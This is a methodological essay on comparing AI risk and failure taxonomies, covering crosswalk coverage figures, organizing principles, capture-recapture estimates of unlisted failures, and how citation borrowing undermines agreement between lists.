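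Reporting the result at several levels, as in the table for the executive order, avoids having to choose one level. It works only if both lists have levels or the mapper invents them, and in the worksheet example three invented classes could give 33%, 67% or 100%. Results can also usefully be reported by match type. The map benchmark separates places with identical labels, places with the same meaning and places that fit only a main category, so readers can decide which to count. With either approach, people who want a single number will still choose the one they prefer.

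Weighting by cases handles splits well. Suppose the engineer's log has 100 errors, 30 of them in bad weather. Splitting those 30 among more rows doesn't change their total, so weighted coverage stays the same if broad matches count. Merging rows can still change it. If she merges bad weather with an unmatched row of five errors, those five count as covered too.

Sorting cases into new categories also takes a lot of work. To combine nine safety datasets, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reduced their labels to 19 shared categories and then to 15. Translating the old labels directly into the new ones introduced mismatches and noise, so the researchers relabelled everything. Three language models agreed on whether an example was unsafe and on every category it violated for 20,133 examples, and human experts judged the rest. One merger combined hate speech with discrimination,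 so in the new scheme a dataset with only hate speech would appear to cover both.

The remaining option is to publish the unmatched entries by name. This suits the engineer best, because splitting a matched row does not change her original four unmatched rows. Under the exact rule, five kinds of weather would join them, but the reason would be clear from the list. Zeng and colleagues named the level-3 categories missing from all three benchmarks, including automated decision-making and discrimination, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) commends them for documenting coverage this way. Galdon Clavell and colleagues follow a similar policy, which they call "named gaps over weak matches".

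The method works only if the mapper is willing to leave entries unmatched. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, maps each category in its source datasets to the closest hazard on a list from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. That is reasonable for pooling test questions, but a mapper who always takes the closest entry will never report a gap. Partial gaps stay hidden too. At level 3, a policy that leaves out some types of harassment shows no gap, because harassment itself has a match. Readers would also struggle to compare dozens of taxonomies using dozens of lists of names.

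### Why no single figure is correct

Coverage is a share of entries, and entries have no fixed size. Bad weather could be one failure or five, and fog alone could be divided into thin and dense, or day and night. An engineer stops dividing when more entries wouldn't change what she does. Eticas stops where one test protocol is enough, and the AIR 2024 team stopped roughly where the policies had no more separate terms. All three rules are sensible, but they would give different counts for the same subject. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement", and keeps each dataset's original labels so that readers who disagree can redo the mapping.

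Splitting or merging categories can't reverse every ranking. If benchmark A covers every category that benchmark B covers, and some others, then splitting categories can't put B ahead, as long as each piece keeps its parent's matches. Merging can at most produce a tie. If each benchmark covers something that the other lacks, the order can reverse. HEx-PHI covers 23 categories and HarmBench covers 12, but Zeng and colleagues note that HarmBench concentrates on catastrophic risks. If HarmBench covers even one such category that HEx-PHI lacks, dividing that category finely enough would put HarmBench ahead.

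## How different organizing principles change the result

Two lists with equally specific entries can have none in common if one sorts accidents by cause and the other by result. The coverage figure then mostly reflects how each list sorts accidents.

### One accident, several entries

The Bosch list is based on a chain of four links in ISO 21448. Something in the scene (the triggering condition) activates a weakness in some part of the system (the functional insufficiency). That part then produces a wrong result (the output insufficiency), which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle.

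Abrecht and colleagues give an example in which a network misses a stop sign because the scene contains an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool the network, and the car may not stop. They trace the weakness to brittleness, one of their safety concerns.

| Link | In this accident | Where an engineer would find it listed |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the weakness | brittleness | the Bosch list |
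| Functional insufficiency | this network overlooks signs near such patches | a test report on the network |
| Triggering condition | the adversarial patch | a list of attacks |
| Output insufficiency | the missed stop sign | a list of detection errors |
| Hazardous behaviour | the car drives on | a list of hazards for the whole vehicle |

Suppose one published list contains "brittleness", another "adversarial patch" and a third "missed stop sign". All three entries describe the same accident, but none is an exact, close, broad or narrow match for another. The right match type is therefore "related", and coverage is zero in every direction.

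Counting related entries as matches has the opposite problem. Changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise can also expose a network's brittleness, and a network can miss a sign for many reasons besides brittleness. Nearly all of the fourteen Bosch concerns can either make a network miss a sign or keep the team from noticing that it does. For example, leakage of test images into training can hide misses by inflating the test scores. A list whose only entry was "missed detection" would then cover almost the whole Bosch list. Counting causal links as matches can therefore raise the coverage figure from 0% to nearly 100%.

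### Missing properties and their sources

Sämann and colleagues describe much the same chain in different terms. They call a network's weaknesses "insufficiencies". Some come from the way all such networks work, and others from development choices, such as the network's design or training data. When particular data trigger an insufficiency, the network makes an "error", and an error in a critical situation can become a "failure" of the whole driving system, such as unnecessary braking. The engineer's worksheet has a missed sign in its failure column, but Sämann and colleagues would call it an error, so matching the two by the word "failure" would pair different steps in the chain.

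The five insufficiencies listed by Sämann and colleagues are all missing properties, such as a lack of generalisation or robustness. Abrecht and colleagues list sources in their Bosch list, and they see this as the main difference between the two lists. For example, a network trained on European cities may do worse in Asia. Sämann and colleagues file this under a lack of generalisation. The Bosch list would put it under domain mismatch or insufficient coverage, which are the reasons the network generalises badly.

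The two lists don't follow their organizing principles strictly. "Brittleness" and "lack of robustness" have almost the same definition, and both include sensor noise and adversarial attacks. Yet Abrecht and colleagues treat this problem as the source of a weakness, while Sämann and colleagues treat it as the weakness itself. "Incomprehensibility" and "lack of explainability" are another such pair. Someone matching entries between the lists would accept both pairs after reading the definitions, but might reject them after reading only the stated principles.

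On a strict reading, only these two pairs match. They cover 2 of the 14 Bosch concerns (14%) and 2 of the 5 insufficiencies (40%). If shared cases and causal links also count, coverage rises to at least 10 of the 14 concerns (71%) and all 5 insufficiencies (own count, with no second coder). Six of the eight additional concerns, including poor labels and domain mismatch, count because they can damage generalisation.

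The strict figure of 14% makes the lists look more different than they are. Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns into four groups, and only one, with four entries, is about the characteristics of networks. Both strict matches are in that group, so Sämann and colleagues match half of it. The other ten concerns are about the outside world, the data, and testing. Sämann and colleagues also discuss data and development, but as reasons for the five insufficiencies, so a mapper who extracted only the five headings would miss that discussion.

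### Four principles among eighteen frameworks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues found four ways of organizing risk among the 18 frameworks to which they map the Eticas taxonomy.

| Organizing principle | Frameworks | Example of the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | MIT Repository, NIST's generative AI list, AIR 2024 (and Eticas itself) | privacy, misinformation, environmental harm |
| Life-cycle stage | IBM's AI Risk Atlas, the four functions of NIST's framework | input, inference, output |
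| Source of risk | the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee | endogenous, application, derivative |
| Ethical principle | the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention | transparency, accountability |

Each organizing principle seems to suit a different job. Auditors can plan tests around types of risk, developers can work through stages, and governments can agree on principles more easily than on details.

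Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they mapped the TC260 framework only at the level of whole categories because translating between organizing principles takes extra work. TC260's three groups are, roughly, risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and knock-on effects. The Eticas entry on leaks of sensitive information covers both a model that recites its training data, which would probably belong in the first group, and a model that repeats what a customer typed into it, which could belong in the second. Linking the entry to either group would be partly wrong.

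Mapping whole categories avoids such errors, but the result is harder to interpret. Eticas shows a close match with China's TC260 framework for bias, privacy and security, but no match for the other five public Eticas categories, which include reliability and transparency. A reader can't tell whether TC260 omits those subjects or spreads them over its three groups.

These labels describe only a framework's main divisions. IBM lists a group for AI agents, a kind of system, alongside its stages, and NIST's generative AI list mixes sources of risk with kinds of harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that many catalogues put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" on the same level, although the first is a mechanism, the second a harm and the third a root cause. Auditors need to keep these apart because they measure the harm, look for it through the mechanism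 and recommend changing the cause.

Even careful authors find it hard to separate causes from mechanisms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, and in the next sentence call "dataset bias" a mechanism, though the two are nearly the same thing. Anyone mapping one taxonomy to another should therefore check where each entry falls in the causal chain and not rely on the list's label.

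### Problems, remedies and duties

Some lists contain safety measures instead of concerns. Suppose the engineer compares the Bosch concerns with a list that includes sensor fusion, which combines the camera with other sensors. According to Abrecht and colleagues, sensor fusion can help with brittleness, with objects that flicker in and out of detection, and with estimating uncertainty. Brittleness also has other remedies, such as training on adversarial images. Linking problems to remedies is useful because a blank beside a concern shows her that she has no safeguard for it. But the number of links doesn't measure how much the two lists have in common.

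Abrecht and colleagues keep concerns separate from remedies partly because a list of concerns can carry over from one driving project to the next, while a remedy usually depends on the particular system. They criticise the list by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for mixing the two. That list includes monitoring, a remedy, beside problems such as robustness. Anyone counting coverage in it would have to take out the remedies first.

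Legal duties and management standards are even less like a list of failures. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, published in August 2026, tries to reconcile three such documents. The EU AI Act is binding law, and its duties depend on an AI system's purpose and on who supplies or uses it. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on how to manage risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, and a company can be certified as meeting them.

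Because of these differences, the paper warns that ordinary crosswalks can fail silently. For example, a crosswalk might link a company-wide control on data quality to Article 10 of the AI Act, which also covers data. But the company must meet Article 10 separately for each high-risk system, so the control alone may not be enough, and the crosswalk wouldn't show the gap. Similarly, a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prove that a product complies with the Act. Companies will be able to presume compliance from meeting a standard only once the EU has adopted harmonised standards for that purpose.

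The three documents can also lead to different risk ratings for the same system without any of them being wrong. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk because it appears on a list in the law. A bank that measures its own system's risk using NIST's approach may find that the risk is modest. The paper recommends recording both ratings so that a low measured risk doesn't obscure a legal duty.

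To keep such differences visible, it compares the documents in five layers. Its example is protection against discrimination:

1. The normative purpose is the aim of protecting people from discriminatory outcomes.
2. The governance subject is whoever or whatever the document governs. At this layer, the example has the organisation's fairness policy.
3. The risk logic is the way of judging risk, here a method for measuring harmful bias.
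4. The control architecture contains the specific obligations, such as those in Article 10.
5. The evidence and assurance layer contains the proof, such as a documented bias evaluation.

This is a sensible checklist for a mapper, because two entries that differ at any layer are at best a close match. The paper then sorts the three documents into eight "governance domains", such as human oversight and data governance. This second table is less informative because the domains are meant to hold what the documents share, so all 24 cells are full and a subject that only one document covers has no row. The Act's outright bans, for instance on social scoring, appear in the comparison by layers but not among the eight domains. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested the scheme in the field, though it works through two examples, a hospital system that ranks scans and a credit-scoring system.

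### Two blank cells in a crosswalk

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page collects tables that link its framework to other documents, most of them from outside organisations. In April 2024 NIST added the *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338:2023* from INCITS, an American standards body. It also covers ISO/IEC 5339, an international standard with guidance for AI applications. One table in the crosswalk compares NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI with that standard's clause on trustworthiness.

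Five of NIST's seven characteristics have a counterpart in ISO/IEC 5339, and the cells for "safe" and "privacy-enhanced" are blank. INCITS warns that the lists don't align exactly, so the blanks alone don't show that the international standard ignores safety and privacy. INCITS describes NIST's characteristics as "socio-technical system attributes", which depend on people and institutions as well as on the software. ISO/IEC 5339 instead lists non-functional characteristics, which describe how well an application works rather than what it does.

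The standard's own text shows that the two blanks have different meanings. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC 5339 without changes. Its clause on trustworthiness has no subclause on privacy, but privacy appears in several other places:

- in the definition of transparency, which includes telling people how the system protects their privacy;
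- among the common ethical concerns, as the collection and disclosure of personal data;
- in the questions that a producer of AI systems should answer;
- in the questions for the community that the system affects.

The standard therefore covers privacy, but mostly under ethics and law, so a search of the trustworthiness clause alone would miss most of it. It covers safety much less. Safety is listed among the themes of various AI principles, and an annex mentions a regulator who ensures the safety of wind-turbine blades. The questions for producers cover risk in general and don't mention safety. The blank for "safe" is thus closer to a real gap, although the standard refers readers elsewhere for risk management.

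ISO/IEC 5339's list of trustworthiness elements comes from an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). A published summary of that report places privacy protection and functional safety under mitigation measures. If ISO/IEC 5339 took only the qualities from the report, and not the mitigation measures, that would explain why its list omits both.

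Some of the filled cells have the same problem. The table matches NIST's "secure and resilient" to a subclause on resilience, which is about recovering from faults and doesn't mention security. "Accountable and transparent" has a counterpart only for transparency. Security and accountability appear among the ethical themes, as safety does. If NIST had listed security, resilience, accountability and transparency separately, the table would have four blanks, and coverage would fall from 5 of 7 (71%) to 5 of 9 (56%).

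The crosswalk also gives controllability the same subclause number as predictability, though the standard defines them in separate subclauses. The error is minor, but a reader who followed the reference would find the wrong definition. NIST checks how accurately submissions reflect its own framework, and says that listing a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

### Sorting everything into a third scheme

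A pivot scheme, like the fifteen categories that Semitsu and colleagues used for policy documents, avoids much of this translation because the mapper sorts every list into the same categories. It also needs only 74 crosswalks for 74 lists, while comparing them in pairs would take 2,701. But the pivot has its own organizing principle, which affects where the lists seem to agree.

When Slattery and colleagues built the MIT Repository, they found that some source documents explained how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed kinds of harm. The causal documents' categories often didn't fit specific harms and were too broad to be useful alone, so the team made two schemes. The domain scheme has the 24 subdomains used for the coverage figures given earlier. The causal scheme classifies each entry by whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and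 whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of the three classifications also has an "other" option.

The table below sorts five entries both ways (own coding, from the published definitions).

| Entry | By domain | By cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop sign | lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Brittleness | lack of capability or robustness | AI, unintentional, timing unclear |
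| Adversarial patch on a stop sign | security vulnerabilities and attacks | human, intentional, after deployment |
| Model recites private training data | loss of privacy | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| Company trains on private records without consent | loss of privacy | human, intentional, before deployment |

Suppose one list contains only the missed sign and another contains only the model that recites private data. The lists match completely when sorted by cause and have nothing in common when sorted by domain. If each list instead contains only a different privacy entry, they match completely by domain and have nothing in common by cause.

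The published totals also look different under each scheme. The average document covers only a third of the subdomains, so the lists look patchy when compared by domain. When entries are coded by cause, 62% describe risks after deployment and only 13% describe risks before it, so the field seems to share a focus on systems in use. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one counts documents and the other counts entries. The causal scheme also has only three answers to each question, and a list with a couple of dozen entries could easily use all of them. Some of the apparent agreement by cause therefore comes from coarse categories.

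The "other" category accounts for 21% of the entries on who causes the risk, 25% on timing and about 30% on intent. An entry can be classified this way because the risk involves both humans and AI, because it spans both periods, or because the source was vague. Two lists may therefore both have entries under "other" that have nothing in common.

The domain scheme has a different weakness because Slattery and colleagues put each entry only in its most relevant subdomain, even if several apply. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which belongs under both misinformation and malicious use. If one list calls it "false political content" and another "propaganda campaigns", a coder who follows the wording could put the two entries in different domains, and the shared risk would be counted as a gap in each list.

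A pivot also depends on the taxonomy it was built from. Slattery and colleagues adapted their domain scheme from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, and had to add categories for attacks on AI systems, safety failures and competition between developers. They acknowledge that starting from an existing framework creates a "lens" that may not fit the perspective of the original documents. To limit this, they coded each risk by its exact wording.

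Using both schemes at once would separate the five entries in the table, but most pairs of lists would then appear to share very little, however similar their subjects. The causal scheme allows 27 combinations of answers, so combining it with the 24 subdomains gives 648 cells. The team could code 1,480 entries by cause, an average of about two per cell across all 74 documents.

The links of the ISO 21448 chain make a better pivot for the engineer than either MIT scheme because they correspond roughly to her worksheet. She can label every published entry as a source, a trigger, a wrong output or a dangerous behaviour, and count coverage separately for each link. The Bosch concerns would count as sources, and the detection errors that Sämann and colleagues name would count as wrong outputs. If she then has few triggers, she needs a list of road conditions and attacks. Another list of causes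 won't help her much, even if it has many new entries.

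## Estimating how many failures no list contains

Even after the engineer has worked through every published list she can find and added whatever her worksheet lacked, some failures may still be on no list at all. Coverage can't reveal them, because it only compares lists with one another. Capture-recapture is the one formal way to use the overlap between lists to estimate how many failures they all omit. It estimates the size of a population from independent samples, and biologists use it to count animals. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) traces the idea back to the 1600s and mentions that Laplace used it in 1802 to estimate the population of France. The paper applies it to incomplete lists of victims to estimate the number of killings and disappearances in Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000.

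### From overlap to an estimate

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch 20, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 30 fish, and 12 of these have marks. If the fish have mixed well, the marked share of the second catch should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake. With *n1* for the size of the first catch, *n2* for the second, *m* for the marked fish in the second and *N* for the unknown total:

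m / n2 ≈ n1 / N, so N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, which here gives 20 × 30 / 12 = 50 fish. The same arithmetic works for two lists of failures that have 20 and 30 entries and share 12.

| | On the second list | Not on the second list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first list | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not on the first list | 18 | 12 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 50 |

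The second list includes 12 of the first list's 20 entries, so it seems to catch 60% of failures. If that rate holds for all failures, its 30 entries are 60% of a total of 50. The two lists together name 38 different failures, so an estimated 12 are on neither.

A single list is not enough to estimate how many failures it misses. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) make this point about factory inspectors in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*. One inspector's counts cannot separate the number of defects from the share the inspector notices. Likewise, a list of 20 failures could contain all the failures there are or a tenth of them.

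With numbers this small, the estimate is also very uncertain. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, use a version by Webster and Kemp that comes with a formula for its variance:

N ≈ (n1 − m + 1) × (n2 − m + 1) / m + (n1 + n2 − m)

For the two lists, this gives an estimated total of 52 failures, with a standard deviation of about 8 and a 95% range from 36 to 69 (own arithmetic). The lower end is impossible, since the lists already name 38 failures. The number missing could therefore be anywhere from none to about 30, even if every assumption behind the method holds. The range itself may be unreliable because, according to *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, the variance formulas for a similar estimator often perform poorly in small samples.

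### How the assumptions fail for taxonomies

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes that the population is closed (no failures appear or disappear between the two lists), that the mapper has matched the entries correctly, that the lists are independent, and that every failure has the same chance of getting onto a given list. The table shows how much the estimate in the example changes when one of these assumptions fails.

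| What happens | n1 | n2 | m | Estimated total | On neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 20 | 30 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| Both lists split a shared entry into five | 24 | 34 | 16 | 51 | 9 |
| The first list splits an unshared entry into five | 24 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| The mapper accepts three false matches | 20 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 5 |
| The mapper overlooks three real matches | 20 | 30 | 9 | 67 | 26 |
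| Six shared entries turn out to be copies | 20 | 24 | 6 | 80 | 42 |

If some failures of AI agents did not exist when the first list came out, the estimate refers to the time of the second list. A worse problem is that the population of failures has no clear definition. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) discusses when it makes sense to call a database complete. A database can be complete for the members of the United Nations, but the idea makes no sense for Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin but may also have liked going for walks or eating chocolate, and no rule settles which of these count. Failures are more like hobbies, since their number depends on how finely the lists divide them. As the table shows, splitting an entry can raise or lower the estimated number of missing failures even though the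 system has not changed.

Matching errors can also make the estimate too high or too low. In Gosky, *Bayesian Analysis and Matching Errors in Closed Population Capture Recapture Models*, a laboratory identifies animals by DNA from their hair and may be unable to tell close relatives apart. Two animals are then counted as one, and the estimate is too low. A lenient mapper makes the same mistake by treating two different failures as one.

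For the Bosch and Siemens lists, the estimate depends heavily on how strictly the mapper matches entries. If the two kinds of drift count as one entry, as in the overlap figures, the lists have 14 and 23 entries. The strict reading found eight shared entries, which gives an estimated total of 14 × 23 / 8 = 40. Together the lists name 29 of those, so 11 are missing. The lenient reading found 13 shared entries, which gives a total of 25, with only one missing. Neither estimate is reliable, since the Siemens team used the older Bosch list as a source.

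Copying like this breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose the people who compiled the longer list in the example took six of the twelve shared entries from the shorter one and would not have found them otherwise. Their own search then produced 24 entries, six of them shared, so the estimate rises from 50 to 20 × 24 / 6 = 80. The lists still name 38 failures, but that is now less than half of the estimated total instead of three quarters. If they would have found the six anyway, the estimate stays at 50, but an outsider can rarely tell whether they would have.

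Two lists can look more complete than they are even if neither copied the other, because some failures are obvious to everyone. Imagine a system with 110 failures. Ten are so obvious that everybody lists them, and each of the other 100 has a 10% chance of appearing on any given list. Two people working separately would each list about 20 failures, and they would share the ten obvious ones and about one other. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 11, or about 36. Since the two lists name 29 different failures between them, the engineer would conclude that about seven are missing, when 81 are.

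Differences in scope have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Das and colleagues imagine two regions with equal populations. One list includes 90% of the people in the first region and 10% of those in the second, and the other list does the reverse. If there are 100 people, each list has 50 names, only nine names are on both, and the estimate is 278. Estimating each region separately gives the correct figure of 50 people per region. The same problem can arise with two taxonomies when one is mostly about data and the other mostly about attacks. An engineer could estimate data problems and attacks separately, but each estimate would rest on only a few entries.

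Das and colleagues stress that some such assumption is unavoidable, because without one, data on the people listed provide no information about how many people are on no list.

### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao published a formula in 1987 that copes better with obvious failures. It needs several lists, and it uses only *f1*, the number of failures on exactly one list, and *f2*, the number on exactly two:

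number missing ≥ f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose that each of *N* failures appears on λ lists on average, and that its appearances follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Then the expected numbers are:

- on no list: N × e^(−λ)
- on exactly one list: N × λ × e^(−λ)
- on exactly two lists: N × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the second line and dividing by twice the third gives N × e^(−λ), which is the first line. So if all failures are equally easy to spot, the formula gives the number missing. If some are harder to spot than others, the formula gives a lower bound, because the failures nobody has listed tend to be harder to spot than those listed once or twice.

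In the example with 110 failures, if ten people work separately, about 35 failures should appear on no list, 39 on exactly one and 19 on exactly two. The bound is 39² / (2 × 19) = 40. Multiplying this by 9/10, a standard correction for having only ten lists, gives 36, very close to the expected 35. The ten obvious failures are on all ten lists, so they don't enter the calculation.

Copying still distorts the result. If ten of the 39 failures that appear on only one list are copied onto a second, *f1* falls to 29 and *f2* rises to 29. The corrected bound drops from 36 to 13, although nobody has discovered anything.

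### A list with one eighth of a hazard missing

Schnitzer and colleagues name the literature behind each of their 24 AI hazards. Two hazards have one source, sixteen have two, three have three and three have four. If the cited sources are treated as lists, the formula gives a bound of 2² / (2 × 16) = 0.125 missing hazards. Taken at face value, this would make the list about 99% complete.

Schnitzer and colleagues make no such claim. They call the list initial, say they built it around the needs of one project, the power-grid fault detector, and expect to find more hazards in other projects. The list also has no entry matching the Bosch concern about misalignment, and that one known omission already makes the number missing eight times the estimate. A lower bound of 0.1 doesn't strictly contradict this, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to keep looking.

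The bound is meaningless because the sources are not independent searches for hazards. Schnitzer and colleagues found the hazards in the literature, but they give only a few references for each, usually two, and don't claim that no other work names it. Sixteen hazards may have exactly two sources only because they chose to give two references. If they had dropped one reference from each of eight of those hazards, *f1* would be 10, *f2* would be 8, and the bound would rise to about 6, with the same 24 hazards on the list.

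Many of the sources were too narrow in scope to name the other hazards. One of the two references for over- and underfitting is a paper about overfitting, and one of the two for wrong labels is about classifying earthquake damage. Neither paper tried to list what can go wrong with AI, so we can infer nothing from their omission of data poisoning.

The same table can produce a very different estimate. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2020 Bosch list for eight hazards and a general paper on sources of AI risk for nine, with two hazards in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from these two sources is 8 × 9 / 2 = 36 hazards, so 12 would be missing from the list of 24. This is no more trustworthy than 0.1, because a source cited for eight hazards may contain more. Using the method properly would require reading each of the broader sources in full and recording every hazard it names. That would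 remove the problem with citations, but not the problem of sources borrowing from one another.

### Tests against known totals

Nobody knows how many ways a neural network can fail, so nobody can check an estimate of that number. Software engineers have checked this kind of estimate on documents with a known number of defects. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the defects that more than one of them finds correspond to the marked fish.

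Eick and colleagues were the first to apply the method to software inspections, in the early 1990s. They had no documents with a known number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought so. This is weak support, because the inspectors' impressions, like the estimates, depend on the defects that somebody found.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used a better test. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, six to eight professionals had read each of a set of documents describing what software should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two or more from each document's readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number. The table gives the median error for three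 kinds of model.

| What the model allows to differ | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −36% | −28% |
| The skill of the inspectors (the Lincoln-Petersen type) | −45% | −34% |
| The difficulty of the defects | −52% | −28% |

All of these estimates are too low. For a document with 29 defects, the Lincoln-Petersen type of model would estimate a total of about 16 from a typical pair of inspectors. The model gave no estimate for 27 of the 139 pairs, presumably because the two inspectors had found no defect in common.

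Chao's estimator had a median error closer to zero but sometimes produced very large overestimates. It also fails when no defect is found by exactly two inspectors, because its formula then divides by zero. With four inspectors and fewer than 12 defects, this happened in about 20% of the simulated inspections. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

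Correcting for a known bias doesn't help an engineer with only one pair of taxonomies, because the correction works only on average. If two inspectors typically produce an estimate 45% too low, the correction would turn the 50 failures in the earlier example into 50 / 0.55, or about 91. Briand and colleagues tried this kind of correction, adjusting the estimate for each document using the errors on the others. The median error across all documents improved, but estimates for single documents were often still far too low or had become far too high. For pairs of inspectors, the correction also roughly tripled the variance of the Lincoln-Petersen type of estimate.

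The errors don't always run in the same direction. Briand and colleagues mention an experiment on program code in which the Lincoln-Petersen type of model overestimated, apparently because the inspectors had already found nearly everything. In *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, which used student course documents containing the students' own mistakes, estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. The study still found them useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again.

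The conditions for these inspections were far better than they are for comparing taxonomies. The inspectors all read the same document and worked separately, and two people removed duplicates from their reports. Comparing two published taxonomies is like using two inspectors, the number with which the method did worst, and the taxonomies' compilers have usually read some of the same literature.

### Counting causes and effects

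Berenberg and Bagrow tried the method on something more like a taxonomy. To estimate how many causes and effects people recognise in total, they used two large collections of statements such as "virus causes sickness", one from Wikidata, the structured database related to Wikipedia, and one from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. Wikidata contributed 5,316 causes and effects and ConceptNet 12,741, but only 208 appeared in both with exactly the same wording. The estimated total was about 326,000.

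Matching only exact wording is too strict, so Berenberg and Bagrow also merged phrases that a language model rated very close in meaning. They lowered the similarity threshold until the software began to merge causes with their own effects, a sign that it was merging too much. The estimate fell to about 294,000, give or take 40,000, and the two collections together seemed to contain about 6% of all causes and effects.

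The margin of 40,000 covers only random sampling error, and Berenberg and Bagrow themselves question whether the two collections are independent. The collections may also differ in scope. Over a third of the Wikidata phrases contain capital letters, probably because many are proper names, while none of the ConceptNet phrases do. If Wikidata leans towards named events and chemicals and ConceptNet towards everyday life, that difference explains part of the small overlap, and the true total is lower than the estimate.

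To get a better figure, Berenberg and Bagrow suggest designing a survey that samples independently and running it several times. The engineer could do this on a small scale by asking at least four colleagues to list, separately and before reading any catalogue, every way the sign detector might fail. They would agree beforehand how specific an entry should be. She would then merge the lists and apply Chao's formula. Colleagues with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the result would probably still be too low. If it came to fifteen, she would have good reason to keep looking, but a result near zero would not justify stopping.

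## Whether agreement shows completeness or common origin

The same entries come up in almost every list the engineer has read for her sign detector. The Bosch list has brittleness and the Siemens list has lack of robustness. The engineers at Volkswagen and Valeo also include robustness, as does ISO/IEC's report on functional safety. Most readers would find this agreement reassuring, and whether they should depends on how the entries got into the lists.

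### The argument from agreement

Written out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different people compiled the taxonomies independently.
2. Each of them had a fair chance of finding any given failure.
3. The taxonomies largely agree.
4. So few failures are missing from all of them.

Suppose each list has a 40% chance of missing a particular failure. Five independent lists would all miss it only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If four of the lists were copied from the fifth, all five would miss it 40% of the time, and the lists would agree perfectly.

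*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how AI agents fail and groups more than sixty kinds of error into six clusters, such as mistakes in using tools, failures of planning, and decline over long tasks. Several of the papers had drawn similar distinctions with different annotators and expert panels. Albayaydh and colleagues consider this agreement better evidence for their clusters than consistency within one team would be.

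Two taxonomies of tool errors are the clearest example of such agreement. ToolScan, from 2024, has seven types, including invented function names and wrong values for tool inputs. A 2025 scheme for agents that call web services has four: choosing or repeating the wrong call, giving wrong inputs, errors while the call runs, and misreading the result. Both teams found agents choosing the wrong tool and supplying bad inputs. They are unlikely to have imagined the same two problems, so the agreement is good evidence that these problems are real.

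Agreement between taxonomies is weak evidence that no other entries exist. Errors during the call and misread results have no clear counterpart among ToolScan's seven types, so two taxonomies can overlap even when one lacks half of the other's categories. Albayaydh and colleagues claim only that their clusters are valid, and concede that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

Their comparison of the clusters with the papers is partly circular, because they made the clusters from those papers. Their search also affected the result. The six clusters closely follow the topics they searched for (tool use, web navigation, planning, coordination and long tasks, and safety) and their decision to admit papers that question whether benchmarks are valid. One match also looks false. They link the failure groups in MAST, the taxonomy of multi-agent failures, to two clusters, one of which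 is about flawed benchmarks. MAST's nearest group is about agents that don't check their own work, whereas flaws such as leaked test answers are a problem for the people who evaluate agents.

The match between ToolScan and the web-service scheme doesn't depend on the clusters, so these objections don't apply to it. But the web-service scheme came out about five months after ToolScan, so its compilers could have read the earlier paper. Albayaydh and colleagues call the two schemes independent without saying how they know.

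### Who cites whom

A reader can look for borrowing in the citations. Schnitzer and colleagues give sources for each of their 24 hazards. They cite the 2020 Bosch paper by Willers and colleagues (number 46 in their bibliography) for eight hazards and a survey of methods for AI safety for seven. Stephanie Abrecht, who worked on both Bosch lists, co-wrote the survey. Schnitzer and colleagues cite at least one of the two papers for eleven hazards. The table compares these eleven hazards with the strict matches from the driving comparison (own count).

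| Siemens hazards | Cite a source with a Bosch author | Cite neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a strict counterpart in the Bosch list | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Without one | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 24 |

For every strict match between the two lists, the Siemens team cites someone from Bosch on that hazard. Without those hazards, strict agreement would fall from 57% of the Bosch list to zero. So the Siemens list can't be an independent check on the Bosch list.

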